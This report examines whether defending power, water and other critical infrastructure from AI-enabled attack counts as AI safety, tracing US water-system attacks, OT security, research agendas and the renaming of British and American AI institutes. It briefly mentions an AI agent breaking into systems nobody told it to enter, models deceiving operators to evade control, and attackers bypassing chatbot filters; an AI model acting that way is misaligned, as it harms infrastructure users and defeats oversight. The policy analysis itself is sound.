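# Whether protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attack is part of AI safety

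## What critical infrastructure, AI-enabled attack and AI safety mean

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. People disagree about whether it includes protecting power, water, transport and similar services from attacks made with AI, or whether that job belongs to cybersecurity and infrastructure agencies. Events in the United States in the summer of 2026 show how the question comes up. In July, hackers hit water systems in several states, and some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates infrastructure protection for the federal government, said about 100 systems were targeted that month (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*). Groups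 linked to Iran were suspected, but it is unclear whether they used AI. On August 19, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, the devices that run pumps in water plants (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

An attack on a utility could be a matter for AI safety if an AI model did part of the attacker's work, because people outside the utility also had a chance to prevent it. The company that built the model might have made it refuse, and researchers who tested it before release might have seen what it could do. The utility has much the same repairs to make whether a person or a model wrote the attack script.

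### Critical infrastructure

The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety, or a combination of these. American agencies use this definition, which dates from October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. A 1998 directive from President Clinton had defined critical infrastructure more narrowly, as what the economy and government need for their minimum operations. The 2001 wording is still law, and Congress often incorporates it by reference into newer statutes, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains. CISA oversees partnerships with industry in 16 designated sectors. Private companies own much of the infrastructure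 in those sectors, so federal plans often depend on their willingness to pay for protection and report attacks.

The statutory test for critical infrastructure concerns what happens when a system stops working, whatever the cause. The Congressional Research Service lists natural hazards, accidents and ageing equipment among the risks to infrastructure, alongside terrorism, organised crime and cyberattacks. A flood and an AI-written program that disable the same pump are therefore the same kind of problem for an infrastructure agency. AI safety is concerned with AI systems and the harm they might do. An AI-enabled attack on a power grid can fall under both headings, and the definitions don't determine which field should deal with it.

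The definition is vague about small systems. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and some local providers serve only a few thousand people. Losing one of these small providers would hardly debilitate the country, but losing many at once might. The Congressional Research Service also points out that an attack on a system outside the statutory definition can still endanger other systems because they are so interconnected.

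In the same law, Congress declared that disruptions should be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and should do as little damage as possible, a goal that does not require stopping every attack. Clinton's directive had been more ambitious, telling agencies to eliminate significant vulnerabilities swiftly. The infrastructure proved too large and complicated for that, and policy moved toward managing risk and toward resilience, the ability of a service to withstand an attack or failure and recover quickly. A utility that keeps the water running by hand while its controllers are down therefore meets part of the law's goal.

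### Operational technology

Many of the most important computers in a water plant or a substation are operational technology (OT). Engineers distinguish these from information technology (IT), the ordinary office computers that handle email, billing and records. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, publishes the government's guidance on securing OT. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do.

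In a simple example, a sensor measures the water level in a storage tank, and a controller compares the reading with the level the operators have chosen. If the water is too low, the controller starts a pump, then stops it once the sensor shows that the level has risen enough. Staff monitor this on a screen and can change the target level. In manual mode, people do all of this themselves. A well-designed plant can switch to manual mode in stages, with less automation at each stage.

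OT is harder to defend than an office network, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Office equipment typically lasts three to five years. OT components last 10 to 15, by NIST's estimate, and whole systems can stay in service for more than 20. Many plants therefore depend on software whose makers no longer issue security fixes. Where a fix exists, the vendor and the operator both have to test it first, because a faulty update could halt the process or make it unsafe. Installing it may also require a shutdown, which the operator must often schedule days or weeks in advance. Restarting a machine, the usual first remedy in an office, may not be possible for equipment that treats water around the clock. Some older devices have no encryption or password protection, and too little memory to add them.

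Security priorities in OT also differ from those in an office, where the security team usually puts the confidentiality of information first. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then availability, with confidentiality last, and treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible on a laptop, but on a control panel it could shut out an operator during an emergency.

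These priorities follow from what OT does. A successful attack on an office network can expose or destroy information, and the losses may be very large. An attack on OT can also damage equipment, release hazardous material, or injure and kill people. OT systems were once fairly isolated because they used specialised hardware and their own protocols. Operators have since connected many of them to business networks and the internet for remote access, and have adopted widely used operating systems and network standards. The connections save labour but also give attackers a way in.

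### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI and failures of AI

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, issued guidelines to help infrastructure owners deal with the risks of AI. SC Media reported that the guidelines came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They divide the risks into three categories.

The category that DHS calls attacks using AI covers the use of AI to "enhance, plan, or scale" attacks on infrastructure, as ClearanceJobs words it. These include physical attacks as well as computer intrusions. A second category, attacks targeting AI systems, covers attacks on the AI tools that infrastructure relies on, such as manipulating the data behind a program that forecasts electricity demand. The third category covers failures of design and implementation, which do not require an attacker. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists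 examples that include inconsistent maintenance, too much or too little reliance on an AI tool, and brittleness, meaning that a system works in familiar conditions but fails in others.

The rest of this report is mainly about attacks in which the attacker uses AI, whether or not the target has any AI of its own. A water plant that runs only on 15-year-old controllers can avoid most of the problems that come with adopting AI tools by not adopting them, but attackers can still use AI against it.

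Other bodies categorized the risks differently in the same year. The US Department of Energy counted four kinds, according to Dark Reading's *Feds*: unintentional failures, attacks against AI, hostile applications of AI, and compromise of the AI supply chain. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), the report on a workshop of officials, researchers and companies from five infrastructure sectors, used two: malicious use of AI, and vulnerabilities and failures of deployed AI. The number of categories seems to matter little, since all three schemes separate hostile use of AI from weaknesses in the AI that an operator has chosen to install. This distinction is useful in practice because an operator can test, restrict or remove its own AI tools but not an attacker's.

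None of these schemes easily fits a case in which an AI system breaks into a utility's computers without being told to, as it might while pursuing some other task, perhaps. This would have the effect of an attack made with AI, but the cause would be a failure of the AI itself. To include such cases, this report defines an "AI-enabled attack" as one in which an AI system does or speeds up part of the work, whether or not a person directs it.

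### The two senses of AI security

The phrase "AI security" causes confusion because it has two meanings, both in official use. One is protecting AI systems from attack. *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, uses the phrase this way and proposes that the president designate AI itself as a critical infrastructure sector. In the paper, AI safety covers building robust systems, from data collection through training to deployment, and AI security covers guarding those systems against outside threats such as tampered training data or model theft. CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same sense in mind when they published guidelines on secure AI development with 21 other agencies and ministries, which Security Magazine's *DHS CISA release joint guidelines for secure AI system development* describes.

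In the other sense, AI security means protecting society from attacks made with AI. The British government adopted this meaning in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In most of these cases, someone causes harm by using a model that works as its makers built it, rather than by attacking the model.

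The two senses of AI security describe different jobs, though success at one can help with the other. A thief who copies a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model outside its developer's control and try to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. Preventing the theft is AI security in the sense of protecting AI systems, and it may also prevent a later attack on a power company. But the overlap is limited, because a developer could guard its model perfectly and still sell access to a customer who uses it against a water plant.

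This confusion causes practical problems for infrastructure companies. Crichton and colleagues found that organisations were often unsure how to combine NIST's framework for managing AI risks with its cybersecurity framework. Their example is a bank that uses AI to help set credit scores. Bias in the scores looks like an AI safety problem, but credit scoring is also a critical function in finance, so the bank cannot easily assign the problem to one team alone. In their workshop report, they also ask whether the distinction is necessary, and answer that companies have little choice but to make it while the frameworks and corporate job descriptions remain separate.

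### Three kinds of harm

Much of the argument about the scope of AI safety is about which harms it should address. Content harms come from what an AI system says or shows, such as false medical advice or a biased assessment of a job applicant. Malicious use means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as attacking a power grid with the help of a chatbot. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot readily stop them.

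The British institute began with some responsibility for all three. When its name changed, Meyer (2025) recalled that its early concerns had included AI-made weapons and the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligent AI, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias. Kyle then excluded bias and freedom of speech from its focus and left them to other parts of the department. The institute remained concerned with cyberattacks and with harm that comes "from the models themselves", with no malicious person behind it.

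Some terms mean different things in OT and AI safety. To OT engineers, "loss of control" means that operators can no longer command their equipment, for example because an attacker has blocked the signals. The attacker's software may still be doing exactly what the attacker wants. In a plant, "safety" refers primarily to preventing injury and death, and a "safety system" is a device that shuts down a process before it becomes dangerous.

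### Three questions in one

Asking whether protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled attack is part of AI safety runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The conceptual question is whether the term "AI safety" properly covers protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attack. Official and scholarly definitions differ on this. Settling it would help a university decide what to call a course and might affect which grants a researcher can apply for, but it would not make infrastructure controllers harder to attack.

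Whether AI safety researchers have useful tools for this work is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the stage of the attack. They know how to measure what a model can do and how to train it to refuse requests. Those skills are relevant to the AI-generated scripts described in the federal warning of August 2026, but less useful to a utility with exposed equipment. *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after intruders knocked out controllers at more than 30 Minnesota water systems in July, CISA advised taking that hardware off the internet. Following that advice requires staff, money and knowledge of the plant, but no expertise in AI.

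The question of responsibility is whether AI safety institutes and similar bodies should have the duty, budget and legal powers to prevent these attacks. Governments can decide this without agreeing on a definition of AI safety. Britain kept cyberattacks in its institute's remit while taking the word "safety" out of the institute's name. A government could accept that these attacks are an AI safety problem in every sense and still leave them to its infrastructure agency, because that agency already knows the utilities. Or it could conclude that they are ordinary cybersecurity but ask an AI safety institute for help because the institute has the people who can test the models.

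## How AI safety came to include cyberattacks on infrastructure

According to a common account, AI safety began as a concern about what AI systems say, such as biased or false output, and later expanded to cyberattacks. The usual evidence is that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The same idea appears in TechRadar's headline, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's directory of national AI policies, attributes the new name to "a broader mandate" covering both safety and security.

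British and American officials already placed cyberattacks within AI safety in 2023, and some researchers had done so in 2021. The main change in Britain in 2025 was to drop bias as a topic.

### Research agendas, 2016 to 2021

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, lists practical safety problems in machine learning, the technique of building programs that learn from data. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". It notes that public discussions often called the effort to reduce such accidents "AI safety". Its running example is an office cleaning robot. Without anyone intending harm, the robot might knock over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for finishing its task, or it might cover up a mess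 instead of cleaning it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" includes an example involving infrastructure, in which an AI system overloads a power grid because it wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of electricity. A hacker using AI to overload the same grid would have fallen outside the paper's scope. The paper lists related problems that it does not cover, including fairness, privacy, security and abuse. A footnote defines security as concerning attacks on a legitimate AI system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition program. Abuse concerns attacks by an AI system under an adversary's control, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" to break into a website. The paper describes research on all the related problems as urgent, but it lists both fairness and AI-enabled hacking among them, so it gave neither a stronger claim than the other to be a safety problem.

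Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered at length the abuse that the 2016 paper had set aside. Its 26 authors drew on a workshop in Oxford of experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. They expected AI to do work that had required skilled people, which would make attacks cheaper and increase the number of possible attackers and targets. The paper considered digital, physical and political security, and its physical examples included taking over self-driving cars and making them crash. Yet it described AI safety as an "adjacent" area of research that dealt with unintended harm, while its own subject was "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes".

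The boundary moved in 2021. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, named four problems for the field:

- robustness, or making systems that can withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks
- monitoring, which includes spotting malicious use
- alignment, or getting systems to pursue human values
- systemic safety, or using machine learning to reduce dangers in the surroundings in which AI operates, "such as cyberattacks"

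"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) included cyber defence under systemic safety and gave two reasons for working on it. First, AI systems run alongside ordinary software, so an intruder who breaks into that software could take control of the AI or steal a model that is too dangerous to share. Second, attackers could use machine learning themselves. Hacking required specialised skills, and a model trained for it could sharply lower that barrier. The paper noted that cyberattacks can destroy physical infrastructure, including power grids. It called the severity of this risk speculative, but observed that neural networks were rapidly learning to write code and that few researchers were applying them to cybersecurity. It proposed using machine learning to detect intruders, find software weaknesses and eventually repair them, and it asked researchers to keep to clearly defensive techniques.

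The 2021 agenda acknowledges the addition, stating that "we also broaden the scope" by including risks from the setting in which people use AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares it with the 2016 agenda and also finds it wider. It still left out fairness and privacy, which it described as related areas that its authors strongly supported. These papers therefore came to include cyberattacks in AI safety but never included bias. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, is an author of all three, so they did not come from rival camps.

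The 2021 addition covered only machine learning research, because Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research that way. A program that finds flaws in a water plant's software would count, but replacing the plant's old controllers would not. Some of their reasons for the addition also fit better than others under the heading of systemic safety, which concerns how AI systems are handled. The risk that an intruder takes over a company's AI fits easily, while the risk that a hacker uses AI against a plant that has none fits less well and is perhaps closer to the malicious use that the paper discusses under monitoring.

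### What governments put in scope in 2023

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), guidance published beforehand, acknowledged that "AI safety" had no agreed definition. It proposed defining the term as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, and added that these harms "could be deliberate or accidental". This definition therefore included deliberate harms, which Brundage and colleagues had treated as a neighbouring subject.

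Such a definition covers almost anything, so the government chose two kinds of risk for the summit, loss of control and misuse. Its examples of misuse were biological attacks, cyberattacks, dangerous new technologies and "critical system interference". The government did not deny that misinformation, bias and mass automation were risks, but it judged that existing international and domestic processes could handle them better. British officials had therefore included attacks on critical systems in the summit's scope and left out bias more than a year before they renamed the institute.

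The UK's AI Safety Institute began with a wider remit. It grew out of a government taskforce and opened on November 2 to test advanced models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Independent's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* quotes Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, describing a remit that ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

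The UK government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says "Both AI safety and security are in scope." It set out four areas for early testing. The institute would assess dual-use capabilities by measuring how much a model could help malicious people, including with "cyber-criminality" and weapons. It would assess societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy and effects on democracy. It would also test whether safeguards held up against determined users, and whether models had abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators. The list mentions infrastructure only as a source of expertise for the people who test safeguards. The institute's remit therefore explicitly included cyberattacks from its first month, but it covered attacks on power or water only by implication.

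The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was more explicit about infrastructure than the British text. President Biden signed it on October 30, three days before the British institute opened. Its first principle is that AI must be "safe and secure", which required dealing with risks involving "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers". The order adopted the 2001 statutory definition of critical infrastructure.

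Biden's order defined a class of powerful models by the serious risk they could pose to security, the economy, or public health or safety, a definition close to the statutory test for critical infrastructure. Its examples of such risks included helping non-experts make weapons, "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations" and evading human control by deception. The Commerce Department was to require companies developing these models to report the results of adversarial tests, including tests of whether a model could discover and exploit software flaws. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Biden also told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could threaten critical infrastructure or energy security, and to develop guardrails against such outputs.

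The order also required federal agencies to assess, at least once a year, how the use of AI might expose each infrastructure sector to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. They had to take steps toward making at least parts of Homeland Security's guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators mandatory. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board would advise on security and resilience related to the use of AI in infrastructure. The order also called for pilot projects in which the Defense and Homeland Security departments would use AI to find and fix flaws in government software.

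The duties concerning operators mostly covered a utility's own AI, while attackers' use of AI was addressed mainly through model testing. However, Homeland Security's guidelines also covered attacks using AI.

The order also addressed bias, mostly under a separate principle on equity and civil rights. The part headed "Ensuring the Safety and Security of AI Technology" covered cyberattacks, infrastructure, weapons, and synthetic content such as fake images. The order's definition of adversarial testing included searching for discriminatory outputs. American policy therefore treated some content harms as part of AI safety, but cyberattacks were not a later addition to them. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

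### The complaint that safety had become an umbrella term

In March 2024, some people were complaining that the meaning of AI safety had expanded in the opposite direction. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) reported for the news outlet Semafor that a term once used by a small group worried about catastrophe had become an "umbrella term" for nearly every drawback of automation. His sources were bothered that it now included bias and diversity. Google's Gemini model had recently depicted America's founding fathers as Black, and some feared that conservatives would come to see all of AI safety as "woke AI", which could hurt work on uncontroversial dangers such as biological weapons.

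Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making sure that banks' AI systems "make fair loans". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group focused on existential risks, advised people to name the specific problem they meant, such as deepfakes. Albergotti agreed, and compared a broad AI safety agency to a workplace safety regulator that also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions.

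Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had established the subject and had always defined safety broadly. She described the British institute as a newcomer that had tried to narrow the term to technical issues with future advanced systems.

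Some evidence supports each side. The research agendas of 2016 and 2021 both treated fairness as a separate topic, which fits Yudkowsky's view. Albergotti also reported that people working on algorithmic bias had until recently considered themselves part of an entirely different field. But Nelson was talking about the staff who handle abuse and harmful content at technology companies, and they may well have used "safety" more broadly. Her description of Britain fits the summit, which chose two risks to focus on, better than it fits the institute, whose founding paper listed biased outputs among its priorities.

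This dispute may help explain the common account that AI safety began with content harms and added cyberattacks later, even though neither side was arguing about cyberattacks. Someone who first came across AI safety in 2023 or 2024, through news about what chatbots would or wouldn't say, could easily get that impression.

### Britain removes bias

Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised the institute's work "won't change". According to the release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus "from the start has been on security".

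Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. He gave a slightly different account in a letter to a committee chair the same day, writing that the change brought the government "into line with public expectations" of such a body, which suggests that it had not met those expectations before.

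Hogarth and Kyle were right that the work on cyberattacks was a continuation, since the institute had planned from the beginning to test whether AI could help with cybercrime. On bias, however, the founding paper contradicts the word "always". It made societal impacts, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination, one of the four areas for early testing, and it gave tools for finding bias in training data as an example of possible research. The staff may never have done much of this work, in which case Kyle could have described their habits accurately, but the published remit still became narrower.

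The government also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The 2023 testing priorities had mentioned neither fraud nor child abuse. The new team extends the institute's work on crime, but it has little to do with infrastructure. When Kyle mentioned critical infrastructure, in both the statement and the letter, he was writing about harm that AI models themselves might cause as the country deploys them more widely, not about hackers using AI to attack infrastructure.

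### Reactions to the British change

Most of the criticism was about the work the institute had dropped. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from its scope, as reported in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against the technology. He also said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to address them. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, called the decision a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

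Kyle left bias to other parts of his department, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help the economy adopt AI responsibly. This partly answers Birtwistle's point, because the department was still working on bias. But Kyle didn't say that either programme would take over the tests for biased outputs that the institute had planned to run on the most advanced models.

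The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a different objection on the day of the announcement. It noted that in English "security" usually implies an adversary, while "safety" also covers faults in the thing itself. An institute that looked only for harms with a clear perpetrator, it argued, would miss AI systems that malfunction while running water supplies or electricity grids.

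That fear had some basis, since the press release's examples of serious risks were all crimes or attacks. Kyle mostly answered it in a later statement and letter, which kept harm from the models themselves among the institute's concerns. The AI Security Institute now lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse. Some of the social side of its old remit also remains, since it studies how AI might influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as critical sectors adopt AI.

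In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research institute AI Now, was concerned with the security of the AI systems themselves. She noted that the British institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory just as AI companies were bringing their models into national security. She argued that those models have their own weaknesses and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would get them approved before they were ready.

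Later summaries have tended to read too much into the new name. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a commentary on an international law blog, treats the renaming as part of a British shift away from AI safety and toward American priorities. It also cites Britain and the United States' refusal to sign a statement on AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. This reading is reasonable for the government's diplomacy and its decision on bias, but it does not fit the institute's continuing work on alignment and control. The OECD's "broader mandate" is harder to defend, since safety and security had both been in scope since 2023. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* gives the institute's present mission as providing governments with a "scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that includes neither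 "safety" nor "security".

### The American and international renamings

The United States changed its AI safety institute's duties as well as its name. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's tests would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Albergotti had described the old institute's mandate as running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Lutnick's list of duties omits privacy, workforce skills and loss of control. Officials may have chosen the word "demonstrable" to exclude risks they considered speculative.

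Lutnick also gave the center duties that have more to do with rivalry between countries than with safety. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. He did not single out critical infrastructure in the announcement, though he told CAISI to coordinate its testing with the Department of Homeland Security, among others.

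Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's description is accurate for cyberattacks, because testing what models can do for an attacker remained a central task. Carvao's reading better explains the new duties and what Lutnick left out.

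American policy has since moved further toward the language of security. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order intended to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while advancing AI (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026), dated the same month, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST.

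The international network of these institutes is the clearest case of a body changing only its name. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described them as technical organisations that "aim to advance AI safety". In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said that the science of testing had to keep pace with the technology and that Britain would coordinate the network. The announcement listed the same ten members and did not add or remove any category of risk.

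## Definitions of AI safety that include or exclude these attacks

Governments could give their institutes names and duties without explaining why hacking a water plant with the help of AI should count as a safety problem. Researchers who have tried to define AI safety do give reasons, and they reach different answers. Four cases bring out where they differ:

- State hackers use an AI model to write an attack script for the controllers in a water plant, much like the scripts in the federal warning of August 2026.
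- An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to enter.
- An AI controller mismanages a power grid, with no attacker involved.
- Hackers get into a water plant's controllers with the manufacturer's default passwords, without using AI.

### Whether anyone intended the harm

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate harm to security. It defines AI safety as the ability of an AI system "to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and AI security as the system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

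Lin and colleagues reason that accidents and attackers call for different tools, which they illustrate with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation to check that it matches. This doesn't work against an adversary, Eve, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. Similarly, they argue, testing an AI system in unusual conditions guards against accidents, while attackers require defences that assume an opponent. They expect clearer terms to help funders direct money to the right kind of work and help regulators write rules that fit the risk.

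Neither definition covers the hackers with the AI-written script. Under these definitions, their attack is not an AI safety problem because they intend harm, and it is not formally an AI security problem because they are attacking a water plant, not the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues do place deliberate misuse under security, but their main example is an attacker who tricks a chatbot into bypassing its safety filters and writing malicious code, which is an attack on the chatbot as well as a misuse of it. Hackers who run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, may have no filters to bypass. Their attack could be classed as ordinary cybersecurity, but then neither AI field would be responsible for the model's part in it.

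The tools also overlap more than the checksum example suggests. The safety mechanisms the paper lists include content filters and training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers use both to make models refuse requests from hackers.

### What needs protecting

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what is at risk. It defines safety as preventing harm that a system does to its surroundings, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders, such as people who try to tamper with its training data.

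A single chain of events can involve both safety and security. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and it hits someone, a security failure has led to the kind of harm that safety work tries to prevent. Qi and colleagues analyse malicious use of AI models in a similar way. A model that helps a criminal is harming its surroundings, which is a safety problem, so developers train it to refuse. Determined criminals then look for ways around the refusals, and defending the safeguards against them is security work.

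Part of their case for keeping the two ideas apart is mathematical. Safety researchers can often treat failures as random. With enough data on the inputs *x* that a system normally meets, they can choose its settings *θ* to minimise the average loss, where the loss *L* measures how bad the result is:

min<sub>θ</sub> E[L(θ, x)]

An attacker does not choose inputs at random. Security researchers therefore try to minimise the greatest loss that any input available to the attacker could cause:

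min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>x</sub> L(θ, x)

A flaw that ordinary use triggers once in a million uses adds little to a system's average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it may be able to trigger it every time. Reliability in ordinary use and resistance to attack can also conflict, since training a model to resist deliberately altered inputs can make it less accurate on normal ones.

The result of this test depends on which system one starts from. Staff at an AI company would see their model as the system and a town whose water plant is hacked as part of its surroundings, so they would class the attack as a safety problem. The same attack would be a security problem to an engineer at the plant, who would see the controllers as the system and the hackers as malicious outsiders. Both are right, so the test doesn't help a government that wants to make one agency responsible for these attacks.

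However, Qi and colleagues want risk managers to cover both objectives, whichever words they prefer, rather than divide up the work. They worry that academics might call for "AI safety" rules intending to include attackers, while legislators take the phrase to mean only accidents. They also found that AI developers' reports tended to neglect security. In the report on one of Meta's Llama models, a search for "safety" gave 299 results and a search for "security" gave five, none about attacks on AI.

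### Whether the harm comes from AI

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a much broader definition in *What Is AI Safety?*. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Strictly, the definition classifies research rather than attacks, so an attack is covered if work to prevent it would aim to reduce harm from AI. It doesn't matter whether the harm is intended. The harms that count include bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and "large-scale cybersecurity breaches".

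They do not claim that everyone uses the term this way. They think many researchers would accept the definition if asked but still treat work on bias as marginal. Their paper is about which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They judge each candidate by whether it explains why the work people already recognise as AI safety belongs together, and whether it helps to reduce harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that narrower definitions hide connections between harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text that contained them. They also argue that a field which rules out some harms in advance will overlook good projects and keep useful experts out of policy discussions. Their definition still excludes some research on AI and society, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over AI or how AI could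 improve political representation, because that work is not mainly about preventing harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted separate names for preventing extinction and making bank loans fair, told Albergotti that "broadening definitions is usually foolish". A related worry is that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced harm the most, though they suspect it would not come first. Their reply assumes that funders can compare an unlikely catastrophe with smaller harms that happen every day, and people in the field disagree sharply about how to do that.

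The word "aimed" makes the definition difficult to apply to infrastructure. Suppose a utility replaces the default passwords on its controllers. Under the definition, this is AI safety work only if the manager is worried about hackers with AI rather than hackers in general. The paper makes nearly the same criticism of definitions based on catastrophe, under which two teams could run similar experiments and only the team that mentioned future AI systems would be doing safety research. The paper's own definition has this problem wherever a defence works equally well against people and machines, as many defences at a water plant do.

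### Whether the harm could be catastrophic

Many researchers reserve "AI safety" for the worst outcomes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose this usage, call it the Catastrophic Conception and cite examples from the field's descriptions of itself. The main reason the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, gives for existing is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. A 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues describes "The AI Safety Problem" as a threat to humanity's survival or its lasting control over its own future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also include the 2021 agenda that added cyberattacks to the field, because it emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", so a person can hold this view and still work on cyberattacks.

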